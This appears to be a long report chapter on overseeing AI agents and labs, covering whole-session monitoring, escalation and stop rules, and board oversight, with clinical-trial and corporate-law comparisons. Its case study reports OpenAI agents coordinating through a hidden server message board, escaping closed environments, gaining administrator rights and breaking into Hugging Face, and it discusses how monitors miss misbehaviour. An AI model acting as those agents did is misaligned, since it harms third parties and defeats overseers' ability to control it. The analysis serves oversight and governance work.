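Many controls on AI assistants work on one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. But every step in a long run can look acceptable even though the user would never have approved the result, as happens with scope drift. A model that works for days also has more chances to find gaps in the controls. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring had to cover where a whole sequence of actions was leading.

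The company paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that its models did this less well during long runs. Its new monitor follows each session as a whole and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

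Pausing the model was the right decision, and probably an easier one because few people were using it. The evidence that the repair works is weaker. OpenAI gave no catch rates, and it tested the safeguards on incidents it already knew about. If the monitor misses a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI may not find out. The monitor also helps only when it is switched on, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

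Another weakness is that the alerts go to the user, who wants the task finished and may be too willing to believe an alarm was false. For high-risk projects, someone outside the team should receive a copy of each alert and of the user's decision.

### Choosing the controls

A contract with an outside partner should require the partner to report incidents directly to the company's overseers and to include the same requirement in any subcontracts. It should list the events that must be reported and set a deadline in hours, since "immediately" is open to dispute. If a regular report is a month late, the partner's access to the company's models should lapse automatically. This will occasionally stop good work because of an error in a form, so the partner needs a named contact who can fix the problem quickly.

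While relations are good, the company should use its right to see records. From the first month, it could ask without notice for the complete record of the work on a few randomly chosen days. Unannounced visits to an office abroad are expensive and may offend people who have done nothing wrong. Permanent access to the partner's logs has much the same effect, because nobody knows which days an overseer will read. The logs won't show work people do on other machines, so the riskiest projects may still need a visit.

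For unattended agents, software can check every session, but people should also read some sessions from beginning to end. These should include sessions that the monitor passed, or nobody will learn what it misses. A few clean sessions are weaker evidence than they seem. If a reader finds nothing wrong in n randomly chosen sessions, the highest rate of problems that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is:

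1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten sessions, this is about 26%. Bringing it below 5% takes about 60 clean sessions. At half an hour each, that is 30 hours of reading, which the invented lab might spread over three months and limit to its riskiest projects. The calculation assumes that the reader would recognise a problem, so the true rate could be higher.

Each unattended run also needs a named person who receives its alerts and can stop it. The owner in the project register may not be enough, because one project can have 160 agents running while its owner is asleep. When the monitor raises an alert, it should pause the run by default and wait for an answer, except when the run's work protects others. The team loses a few hours of work if a run is paused overnight, but if the run continues until someone answers, its safety depends on that person waking up. The company should also limit how many runs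 one person can be responsible for at a time.

Another good reason to call in a person is that an agent's actions keep getting blocked. When Anthropic's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At that point the user should look at the whole session, since the earlier blocked actions may show what the agent is trying to do.

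The simplest control is a limit on run length, which works like reviewing more often. If a person looks at the work only when a run ends, a problem will continue for an average of four hours in an eight-hour run but two and a half days in a five-day run. Restarting also lets the team repeat the instructions. Some valuable tasks need long runs, so the limit should depend on what the agent can access. An agent in a closed environment might run for a week, while one with network access stops after eight hours. A restart that continues from where the last run stopped should count as the same run until someone has examined the work.

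If a company can adopt only one of these controls for its agents, automatic monitoring of whole sessions is probably the best choice, since it works at night and doesn't miss things out of boredom, as a human reviewer might. For outside partners, direct access to the logs would come first.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and how this affects oversight. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, for example by leaving fewer people who know the code well. It could also narrow the gap, because companies can monitor agents continuously, whereas human staff would be unlikely to accept being monitored that way.

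Six of the measures mainly concern the extent of automation. Companies would test AI on research tasks, compare its work with that of people and mixed teams, and ask staff how much time it saves them. They would also track the number and performance of their researchers, how they divide their computing power between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on computing:

computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

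If the lab spent $70 million of a $100 million research budget on computing, computing's share would be 70%. A rise in that share could mean that AI was replacing researchers or that chips had become more expensive. A seventh measure tracks the pace of AI progress by the amount of computing needed to reach a given test score.

The other seven are more directly about oversight. Two are experiments, which test models for misaligned behaviour and find out whether a company's safeguards would catch a model told to sabotage its research. The remaining five come from ordinary work:

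| Measure | What the company records | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' time | How much time staff spend checking AI work | Time spent says little about how carefully they looked |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI influenced decisions such as starting a training run, and who oversaw it | Staff may play down the AI's part |
| Defects | How much AI-generated work proves faulty, grouped by how people had reviewed it | Some faults take years to appear |
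| Subversion | Attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Systems may hide their attempts |
| Permissions | What AI may do, and which actions need human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The last weakness is serious because a company could truthfully write that a person approves every command, even if that person accepts 97% of requests and would miss most of the dangerous ones. The defect measure comes closest to measuring the oversight gap itself, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort. It could also mislead, since closely reviewed work may have more defects only because people chose the riskiest work to review. Choosing some work for close review at random would make the comparison fairer.

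Many of the measures also show automation only after it has happened. Companies would collect most of the figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations help check the results, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

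A company doesn't have to wait for any of this. The invented lab's register already records the tools and network access that the committee approved for each project, which is most of the information for a permission list. Staff could add the actions that require human approval and compare the list with the agents' logs every three months.

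## Acting on warnings and stopping work

Registers, reviews and monitors help people notice problems, but this does little good if the work then continues unchanged. Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Failure to act needs its own remedy, because better monitoring doesn't help when someone has already read the alert and decided to continue.

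### What OpenAI's staff knew and did

Between April and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs and tests exchanged messages they should not have been able to send, got onto the internet from environments that should have been closed, and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later traced the first sign of this to 20 April, but nobody seems to have known about it at the time, so there was no warning to act on.

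In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent taking part in the messaging and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Together, these two behaviours later made the break-in possible. OpenAI hasn't said which team this was, whom the team told, or whether it could have stopped the run.

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using an internal server as a message board. On-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator rights on that server the day before, but they let the run continue after understanding a good part of a real problem. OpenAI hasn't explained the advice. Staff may have been reassured to learn that the alert came from ExploitGym, because it tests whether models can break into systems.

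The next warning was harder to ignore, because the agents overloaded the server and crashed it late on 4 July. The following day, responders found that someone or something had taken control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the security flaw they had found. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders of the response didn't know about it or understand what its messages meant. OpenAI later acknowledged that rebuilding the server had also wiped the board.

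Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' part in the attack until a week after it happened.

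A new alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

| Date | Who knew | Who could have stopped the run | What rule applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team | Unclear | None that OpenAI has described |
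| 27 June | Security responders and on-call staff | Unclear, since on-call staff gave advice and someone else may have decided | Apparently staff judgement |
| 5 July | Leaders of the security response, but not about the messages | Those leaders, whose responders took the server offline | The security incident process |
| 7 July | The same leaders | Whoever approved the restart, whom OpenAI hasn't named | No separate test for restarting that OpenAI has described |
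| 19 July | Security responders | The responders, who did so | The security incident process |

OpenAI already had an incident response plan. In August it promised to spell out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause work or let it resume. Presumably, these points were not clear enough in June.

Stopping the run on 27 June, two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face, might not have prevented the break-in. The company interrupted the work on 5 July, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. A pause in June would have helped only if somebody had used it to find out why the agents were behaving this way, as well as how they had got through.

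There is little evidence for the staff's side of the story. Outside investigators looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, so almost everything known about the May and June decisions comes from OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report gives essentially none of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI's judgement also varied slightly between two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should" have.

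All this happened in less than three months. It is good evidence that a warning can get lost between the person who notices something and the person who can stop the work, even when everyone is alert and the project is only weeks old. It doesn't show how years of routine affect an overseer.

### The cervical cancer study in Auckland

A much slower failure began in June 1966, when senior doctors at National Women's Hospital in Auckland, New Zealand, approved a proposal from their colleague Herbert Green. Most specialists thought that carcinoma in situ, an abnormality in the surface cells of the cervix, could turn into cancer, so they removed it. Green doubted that it could, and wanted to follow some women with the condition without removing all the abnormal tissue. Many of the women didn't know they were part of a study.

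Under the proposal's safeguard, doctors would take a larger tissue sample, which often removes the abnormality as well, if there was concern for a patient's safety. But the proposal set no threshold for this concern, and in practice the judgement was mostly Green's.

Two of Green's colleagues, Bill McIndoe and Jock McLean, examined the women's cells and tissue and became worried that some of the women were developing cancer. They warned the hospital's managers in writing in the early 1970s. A working party of senior staff investigated in 1975, and Green's work continued. In 1984 McIndoe, McLean and two others published the results in a medical journal. Of 131 women whose tests had stayed abnormal, 22% had developed invasive cancer, compared with 1.5% of 817 women whose tests had returned to normal.

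A magazine article by Sandra Coney and Phillida Bunkle finally prompted a public inquiry in 1987, led by Judge Silvia Cartwright. Her 1988 report found that some women had not received adequate treatment, that some had developed cancer and died, and that the hospital had failed to deal properly with its own doctors' warnings.

Some historians still disagree about what kind of failure this was. Linda Bryder argued in a 2009 book that Green was practising cautious medicine, at a time when many women were having unnecessary surgery, rather than conducting an experiment. That is a reasonable defence of the 1966 approval, but a weaker defence of continuing in the 1970s, when the hospital's own laboratory staff were reporting cancers. In 2008, Margaret McCredie and colleagues published a follow-up study of the patients. It found that 31% of the 143 women who had only had small biopsies developed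 cancer within 30 years, compared with fewer than 1% of the 593 who had received standard treatment.

At OpenAI, what staff learned in May and June apparently never reached the people running the July response. In Auckland, the right people received written warnings more than once. But they had approved the study and worked with Green every day, and to act on the warnings they would have had to conclude that their hospital was harming its patients. The hospital needed outside judges and an advance agreement on how many cancers would be too many, rather than a better reporting channel.

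### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Large clinical trials often have both. A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the trial's investigators and sponsor. These committees are the separate safety boards whose findings rarely reached IRBs in 1998. The committee sees interim results for each treatment group. The investigators usually don't, so they can't be tempted to explain away a bad trend. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but would find it hard to justify ignoring a recommendation to stop.

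Before the results come in, the trial's designers set stopping boundaries, which say how strong the evidence must be at each look to justify stopping. This prevents the committee from raising its standard of proof each time bad news arrives, as NASA's engineers did with their damaged joints. It also prevents false alarms. By the usual 5% threshold, a difference between two treatments counts as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the treatments are in fact equally good and the committee looks once, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Looking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Brian Rowe worked out the effect in 1969:

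| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

If each of the five looks used completely new data, the chance would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The actual chance is lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

Statisticians have several ways to bring the total back to 5%. With five looks, the committee could use a threshold of about 1.6% each time. A more popular method starts with a much stricter threshold, which chance alone would cross in about one in 200,000 trials, and loosens it at each look until it reaches about 4% at the last. This makes it hard to stop a trial because of a handful of early cases, but if the treatment is harmful, more patients will receive it before the committee can be sure.

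For example, one trial in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, gave 16,608 women past the menopause either combined hormone pills or a placebo. In 2000 and 2001, researchers told participants about small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among those taking hormones, but the trial continued because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. On 31 May 2002, the monitoring committee recommended stopping because the breast cancer results had crossed their stopping boundary and an index combining the main benefits and harms also indicated net harm. The trial ended after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

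The designers had required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, which seems right when the people at risk are not the ones who want the result. The increase in breast cancer was small, about eight extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. A doctor treating individual patients could not have noticed it, but a committee that saw all the data could, and the committee had agreed beforehand on what would count as a reason to stop.

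### Setting limits for AI projects

An AI company needs some limits of this kind and some much simpler ones. Suppose the invented lab checks every week whether its agents are attempting more blocked actions than usual, and uses the 5% threshold. Over a year with no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

With a threshold of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 5%, but the lab will take longer to notice a gradual increase. The lab might use the looser threshold to prompt someone to look at the data and the stricter one to pause the work.

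When an agent does something that should never happen, such as reaching the internet from a closed environment, a single case is enough to act on without statistics. The late May observation at OpenAI and the discovery of the message board on 27 June were both cases of this kind. If the project's approval had listed "agents in separate runs communicate" as a reason to stop, on-call staff would have had much less to decide.

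AI companies already set some limits in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to halt a model's development if worrying capabilities emerge before the company has suitable protections. OpenAI acted on such a limit on 7 August 2026, when it concluded that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and extended its monitoring. These limits are useful, but they depend on what a model can do, and most of the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in were about what models were already doing. Each company also decides for itself whether its model has reached a limit, so the arrangement is closer to Auckland's 1975 working party than to a data monitoring committee.

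### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a deadline for acting on the most serious alerts from its new monitoring system. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

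The change in what staff have to prove matters more than the deadline. On 27 June, responders seem to have asked whether the activity was bad enough to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to ask whether it was happening at all, which it was. If staff are uncertain, the work now pauses, much as a project with an expiry date ends if nobody renews it.

Several gaps remained when OpenAI published its plans. It was still working out the severity levels, and an alert that the system ranks too low will never trigger the 30-minute deadline. The deadline applies to alerts from the new monitoring system, but the alerts on 27 June and 19 July came from a separate cybersecurity tool, and the May warning came from people. OpenAI says its new escalation process will also cover security signals and employee reports, but these should have the same deadline. OpenAI's documents also differ slightly,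 since the technical report describes ending an experiment as an "option" for those who receive a page. Staff will be quicker to end experiments if the company expects them to.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all the company's research jobs in which models generate output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus* that one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

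The two half-hours and the 35 seconds add up to just over an hour, whereas in July responders took five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping runs. The human decision now takes up most of the remaining time, apart from any delay before the monitor detects a problem. OpenAI has removed that decision in one important case by automatically stopping the job if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the longer term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for all severe problems.

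### A workable escalation rule

The invented lab could manage with three levels:

| Level | Example | Who decides, and when | What happens to the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | An agent repeatedly tries an action that the software blocks | The project's owner, within two working days | It continues |
| Pause | An agent uses a credential that nobody gave it | The on-call responder, within 30 minutes | It pauses at once if unattended, and otherwise at the deadline unless the responder has shown the alarm to be false |
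| Stop | An agent reaches the internet from a closed environment, or agents in separate runs communicate | Nobody needs to | Software stops it and other runs of the same model |

Three "watch" alerts about the same model within a month should count as a "pause" alert. Otherwise the lab could dismiss each one for a sensible reason and never consider them together.

Alerts should go to a named person rather than a shared mailbox, because everyone who reads a shared mailbox can assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. For the "pause" level, the recipient should be from outside the project, and a deputy should receive the alert if there is no reply within ten minutes. Warnings from staff should go to the same person and follow the same levels. The recipient should also see every earlier alert about the same model. On 5 July, this would have shown the message board to the people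 leading the response.

The recipient also needs stop authority, the recognised power to pause a project without first getting its leaders' consent. Data monitoring committees lack this power, but a clinical trial usually runs for months or years, so the sponsor has time to consider a recommendation. OpenAI's agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems, so advice that someone else had to read and accept could easily have come too late.

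It makes sense to let many people pause a project and very few restart it. A mistaken pause usually delays work by hours, while a mistaken restart can undo everything the pause achieved. So the lab could let anyone on a project pause its runs, and any on-call responder pause runs across the company. The main objection is that somebody might use pauses to obstruct a rival's work or win an argument. Recording who ordered each pause and why should discourage this, and a project's leaders can appeal while the run stays stopped.

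Restarting should be a separate decision by someone who neither runs the project nor repaired the fault. An engineer who has just closed a hole will naturally feel that the problem is solved. Before approving a restart, this person should have written answers to four questions:

- What did the model do, and for how long?
- Why did it do this, when its task didn't call for it?
- Which other projects use the same model or the same shared systems?
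- What will tell us within a day if the repair hasn't worked?

On 7 July, nobody at OpenAI could have answered the second question well. The fourth might have mattered more, since agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July. A restarted project should start small, with someone reading its logs the same day.

OpenAI was more careful after the break-in. It paused research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, restored a limited way of running code, and then decided case by case which jobs could resume. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. This order is good, but it gives teams a reason to describe their work as safety research.

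### The cost of false alarms

Even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose a lab starts 1,000 unattended runs a month and two of them are dangerous. If the monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and 2% of safe ones, it will raise about 22 alerts a month, and about 20 of them will be false.

If staff clear each false alarm in half an hour, the lab loses a total of about ten hours of running time a month across 1,000 runs, and two responders spend 20 hours between them. This is manageable, but monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the monitored models use to generate their output.

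Whether to pause on a doubtful alert depends on what the pause costs (c), what the harm would cost (L), and how likely a pause is to prevent the harm if the alert is real (q). Pausing is worthwhile if the probability that the alert is real is greater than:

c / (q × L)

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks, or 336 hours, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. If a pause takes one hour and would always prevent a two-week stoppage, pausing is worthwhile when there is more than a 0.3% chance that the alert is real. If the pause would prevent the stoppage only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 3%, still well below the one-in-12 chance in the example. The calculation leaves out any harm to other companies. It also treats an hour of one evaluation as equal to an hour of a company's most important training,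 which overstates the loss from pausing.

The larger problem is the strain on people's attention. With 11 false alarms for every real one, responders could develop the same approval fatigue as Claude Code's users. A stricter alert threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. A better first step is to have a second person check each week why alerts were dismissed. If someone at OpenAI had done this in the week after 27 June, they would have read that agents were using a server to exchange messages and that the run was continuing. They might have agreed with the decision, but they would have judged it without an engineer waiting for an answer.

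Responders also need to know they won't be punished for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. If managers praise the people who keep training on schedule and question everyone who interrupts it, staff will learn to find reasons why an alarm is probably false. The company should review unnecessary pauses to improve the monitor, but leave them out of decisions about pay and promotion.

### Staff who speak up

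Some warnings come from people without an alert to point to. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The Times saw the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warning. Lack of monitoring turned out to be one of the causes of the incident.

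*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), another summary of the same investigation, reports that the two employees said the company added no further safeguards after their emails. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. Both accounts could be true. The employees reached the top of the company, but the people they reached were also worried about a release date.

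The problem may be old. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The concerns were about security in general and the sources are anonymous, so the article doesn't show that anyone foresaw the July incident. Any large company will have some staff who are unhappy with its security. But executives who have heard such complaints for years without a disaster have a reason to discount the next one.

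A warning about a live project should go to someone who isn't responsible for its deadline. That person should send a signed, written reply saying what the company will do or why it will do nothing. Signing makes it harder to dismiss a warning casually, and the written reason lets someone else check the decision later. If the employee who raised the warning disagrees, they should be able to take it one level higher without asking permission. The 1975 working party in Auckland might have reached a different conclusion if McIndoe and McLean could have appealed to doctors at another hospital.

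Anonymous reporting offers less protection on a small project. If only six people work with a research model, the project's leader can often guess who complained. Employees therefore also need protection after they report, so somebody outside the project's management should check their pay, assignments and performance reviews for a year or two. These checks won't catch all retaliation, since colleagues can also stop inviting someone to meetings.

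California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to let employees who work on serious risks report them anonymously inside the company, and to update the person who made the report at least once a month. That is reasonable for a complaint about company policy but far too slow for a warning about a running project. A team that reported forbidden internet access on 26 May might not have received its first update until 26 June, the day the agents gained administrator rights.

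## Keeping the board's attention

SB 53 also requires large developers to share employees' anonymous reports, and the company's responses, with their directors at least once a quarter. Some warnings should therefore reach the board even when executives would rather not act on them. The board can overrule those executives because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. But if nobody complains about a long-running project, it could continue for years without any director hearing of it.

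### How little a board sees

Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. Suppose a lab has 150 projects, and its board has a safety committee that meets for three hours every quarter. If the committee divided half of that time equally among the projects, each would get less than two and a half minutes a year.

The company's management usually chooses what the directors hear about, since it drafts the agenda and writes the board papers. A project gets into those papers when something about it has changed, such as its budget or its model. If engineers ran the same tests last quarter and will run them again next quarter, an executive has nothing new to report.

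New products compete with long-running projects for the board's time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a committee that meets quarterly would have a release to discuss at about four meetings in five.

### What directors did in 155 board meetings

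Researchers seldom get to see what happens in a boardroom. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained complete minutes from 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 decisions and updates by hand, or about six per meeting. The main results were:

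- In 99% of decisions, management gave the board only one option.
- Boards rejected all or part of the chief executive's proposal in about 2.5% of decisions.
- They asked for more information or a later update on 8% of items, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%.
- In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things.

The directors could have settled disagreements before the vote or outside the meeting, where the minutes wouldn't show them, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that they were rubber-stamping. But in some cases directors dropped their objections. At one company, they wanted to cut the budget substantially, but approved the original after the chief executive said that a cut would come close to a vote of no confidence. Another board with the same complaint made its chief executive write a new budget.

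The directors could ask questions only about what they knew. One chief executive chose a major business partner and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Another chief executive's operating figures became so bad that he stopped reporting them. The directors took many months to agree among themselves that he wasn't the right person for the job.

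These minutes describe how boards behave but can't show whether asking more questions makes a company better run. The companies were also unusual, because ministers appointed the directors, who earned at most $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think other boards behave similarly, since interviews with American directors have given much the same picture. In a summary of the research, they add that larger boards were more likely to ask for information, so a safety committee of three or four people may ask for less than the full board would.

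### When directors are busy elsewhere

To find out whether directors' attention matters, economists have looked for outside events that suddenly take up a director's time. Comparing companies that have busy directors with companies that don't is a poor test, because the ablest directors tend to get the most offers of board seats.

*How Valuable are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) studied large American companies from 2000 to 2013. It counted directors as distracted after events such as a serious illness, a major award, or a merger or crisis at another company where they had an important role. In a typical year, 21.9% of independent directors were distracted. These directors were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings. Companies with more distracted directors had lower profits and market values. For example, a one-standard-deviation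 rise in the share of distracted directors reduced the median return on assets by 2.9%.

The results held when Masulis and Zhang counted only personal events and business events unrelated to poor performance, which makes it less likely that bad directors were simply harming both companies. Accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, which checks the company's accounts, as one would expect if their attention had been doing some good.

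Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, instead studied the deaths of 633 independent directors between 1988 and 2007. When a director died, colleagues on the same committee had to take over some of the work, which left them less time for their boards at other companies. The paper compared those other companies with companies whose directors had sat on a board with the deceased but not on the same committee. After a sudden death, share prices fell 1.55% in the first group and rose a statistically insignificant 0.19% in the second, a difference of 1.74 percentage points.

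The comparison is convincing because both groups had a director who had lost a colleague, and the main difference was the extra work. But share prices measure what investors expect, and investors may have been wrong about how much the directors' time was worth. Falato and colleagues also found more direct evidence of weaker supervision, including lower-quality earnings reports and signs that chief executives were extracting more pay.

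Old projects may also survive because directors are distracted. *Director attention and firm value* (Wang and Verwijmeren, 2020) found that managers became less active when events in unrelated industries distracted their directors. The study looked at companies in general, but a manager can easily put off ending a research project when no director is asking about it.

Extra work elsewhere doesn't always make directors less attentive. *Busy Directors* reports that they supervise a second company more closely when their work at the first helps them do so. For instance, a director who has just dealt with a security breach at a bank might ask an AI company better questions. Limiting how many boards a director can sit on could therefore do some harm.

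None of this research measured safety. The accounting results are probably the most relevant, because an audit committee, like a safety committee, checks information from managers who have reasons to make it look good. The effect probably runs in the same direction for safety, but the percentages don't carry over.

A small committee is especially vulnerable. If each of its four members had an independent 21.9% chance of being distracted in a given year, the chance that at least one would be is:

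1 − (1 − 0.219)^4 ≈ 63%

There would also be about a 21% chance that at least half of the committee was distracted. The lab could name two directors to read the full papers on internal projects, so one can lead the discussion if the other is away.

### What the law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board. Directors also must not knowingly ignore the reports they receive. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case.

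In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) applied this duty to Blue Bell, an American ice cream company. In 2015 three people died after eating its products, which were contaminated with the bacterium listeria. The company recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder sued the directors on the company's behalf.

According to the shareholder, inspectors had found faults at Blue Bell's plants since 2009. Managers received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board's minutes for 2014 include a good report from the state's environmental regulator and a favourable sanitation audit, but none of the positive tests. The directors first discussed the problem on 25 February 2015, two days after the first recall. A month later they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

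The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on important safety reports. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, and that managers regularly told them about operations. Strine, Delaware's chief justice, answered that managers at any company will probably mention some operational issue at every board meeting, so the duty would mean nothing if that were enough to satisfy it. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream, and the court allowed the case to proceed.

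Delaware's Court of Chancery reached a similar decision about Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board didn't discuss it regularly. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations and legal problem, rather than as a reason to question the aircraft's safety. The court found that the shareholders had successfully alleged that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The case then settled for $237.5 million.

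Both decisions came before trial, when a judge has to give the shareholders the benefit of the doubt. Neither court decided whether the allegations were true.

*Caremark* remains a tough standard for liability, according to Strine, who lists cases that courts have dismissed because the board had some kind of reporting system, even if it had failed. In one, a bank had paid $50 million because its employees failed to follow a banking law. Directors don't need to have the best available system, but they must try to set one up and must not knowingly ignore its warnings.

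The safety of an AI company's models would probably count as mission critical, and after the Hugging Face break-in it would be hard to argue that models under development are excluded. But a court might well accept a safety committee that meets regularly, even if it hears only about upcoming releases. The law therefore gives boards a strong reason to have a reporting system, but a much weaker reason to make sure it covers old, little-noticed projects.

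### What is public about OpenAI's committee

OpenAI (2024) formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on safety decisions for the company's "projects and operations". Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the original members. OpenAI later made the committee independent of management and appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, to chair it. Removing Altman from the committee was a clear improvement, but OpenAI promised the committee briefings on major releases, not on every project.

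The four-member committee can stop the release of an OpenAI system it considers unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter testified in court that the committee had delayed some releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's nonprofit mission. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives want.

Delaying a release has little effect on a project that isn't leading to one. The full board could presumably order the chief executive to stop an internal project, but the directors would first have to know about it.

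Outsiders also need to know how often such a committee meets and whether its members attend. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose how many board meetings they held and name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings they should have. Private companies don't have this duty. Any AI company could publish the same figures for its safety committee, along with the hours it spent on internal projects, without revealing anything about its research. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six AI companies aim to hold board committee reviews by 31 January 2027. New meetings like these can be useful too, but outsiders will learn more from a regular record of meetings and attendance.

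OpenAI's directors may have learned late about a major product launch. Helen Toner, a director at the time who later led the workshop report *When AI Builds AI*, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he strongly disagrees with her recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by 2024, replied that an outside review had found that worries about product safety had not led the earlier board to dismiss Altman in 2023, but this doesn't settle what the directors knew about the launch.

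If Toner is right that the board wasn't told, the omission may not have been deliberate. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" and didn't expect it to become so popular. Managers may not tell the board about a project they think is minor, and some of those projects will turn out to be important.

### A board report that doesn't depend on news

The invented lab could send its directors one page every quarter, with the same five lines each time:

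| Line | Example | A question to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oldest projects | Ten projects, the oldest approved four years ago and now on its fifth model | Would we start this today? |
| Overdue reviews | 6 of the 60 due this quarter, including one project that kept running after its permission expired | Why didn't it stop? |
| Renewals without changes | 49 of 54 | What evidence did the reviewers look at? |
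| Warnings closed without action | 23, four of them about the same model | Who closed those four, and why? |
| The directors' choice | One project, presented by someone outside it | What would you change? |

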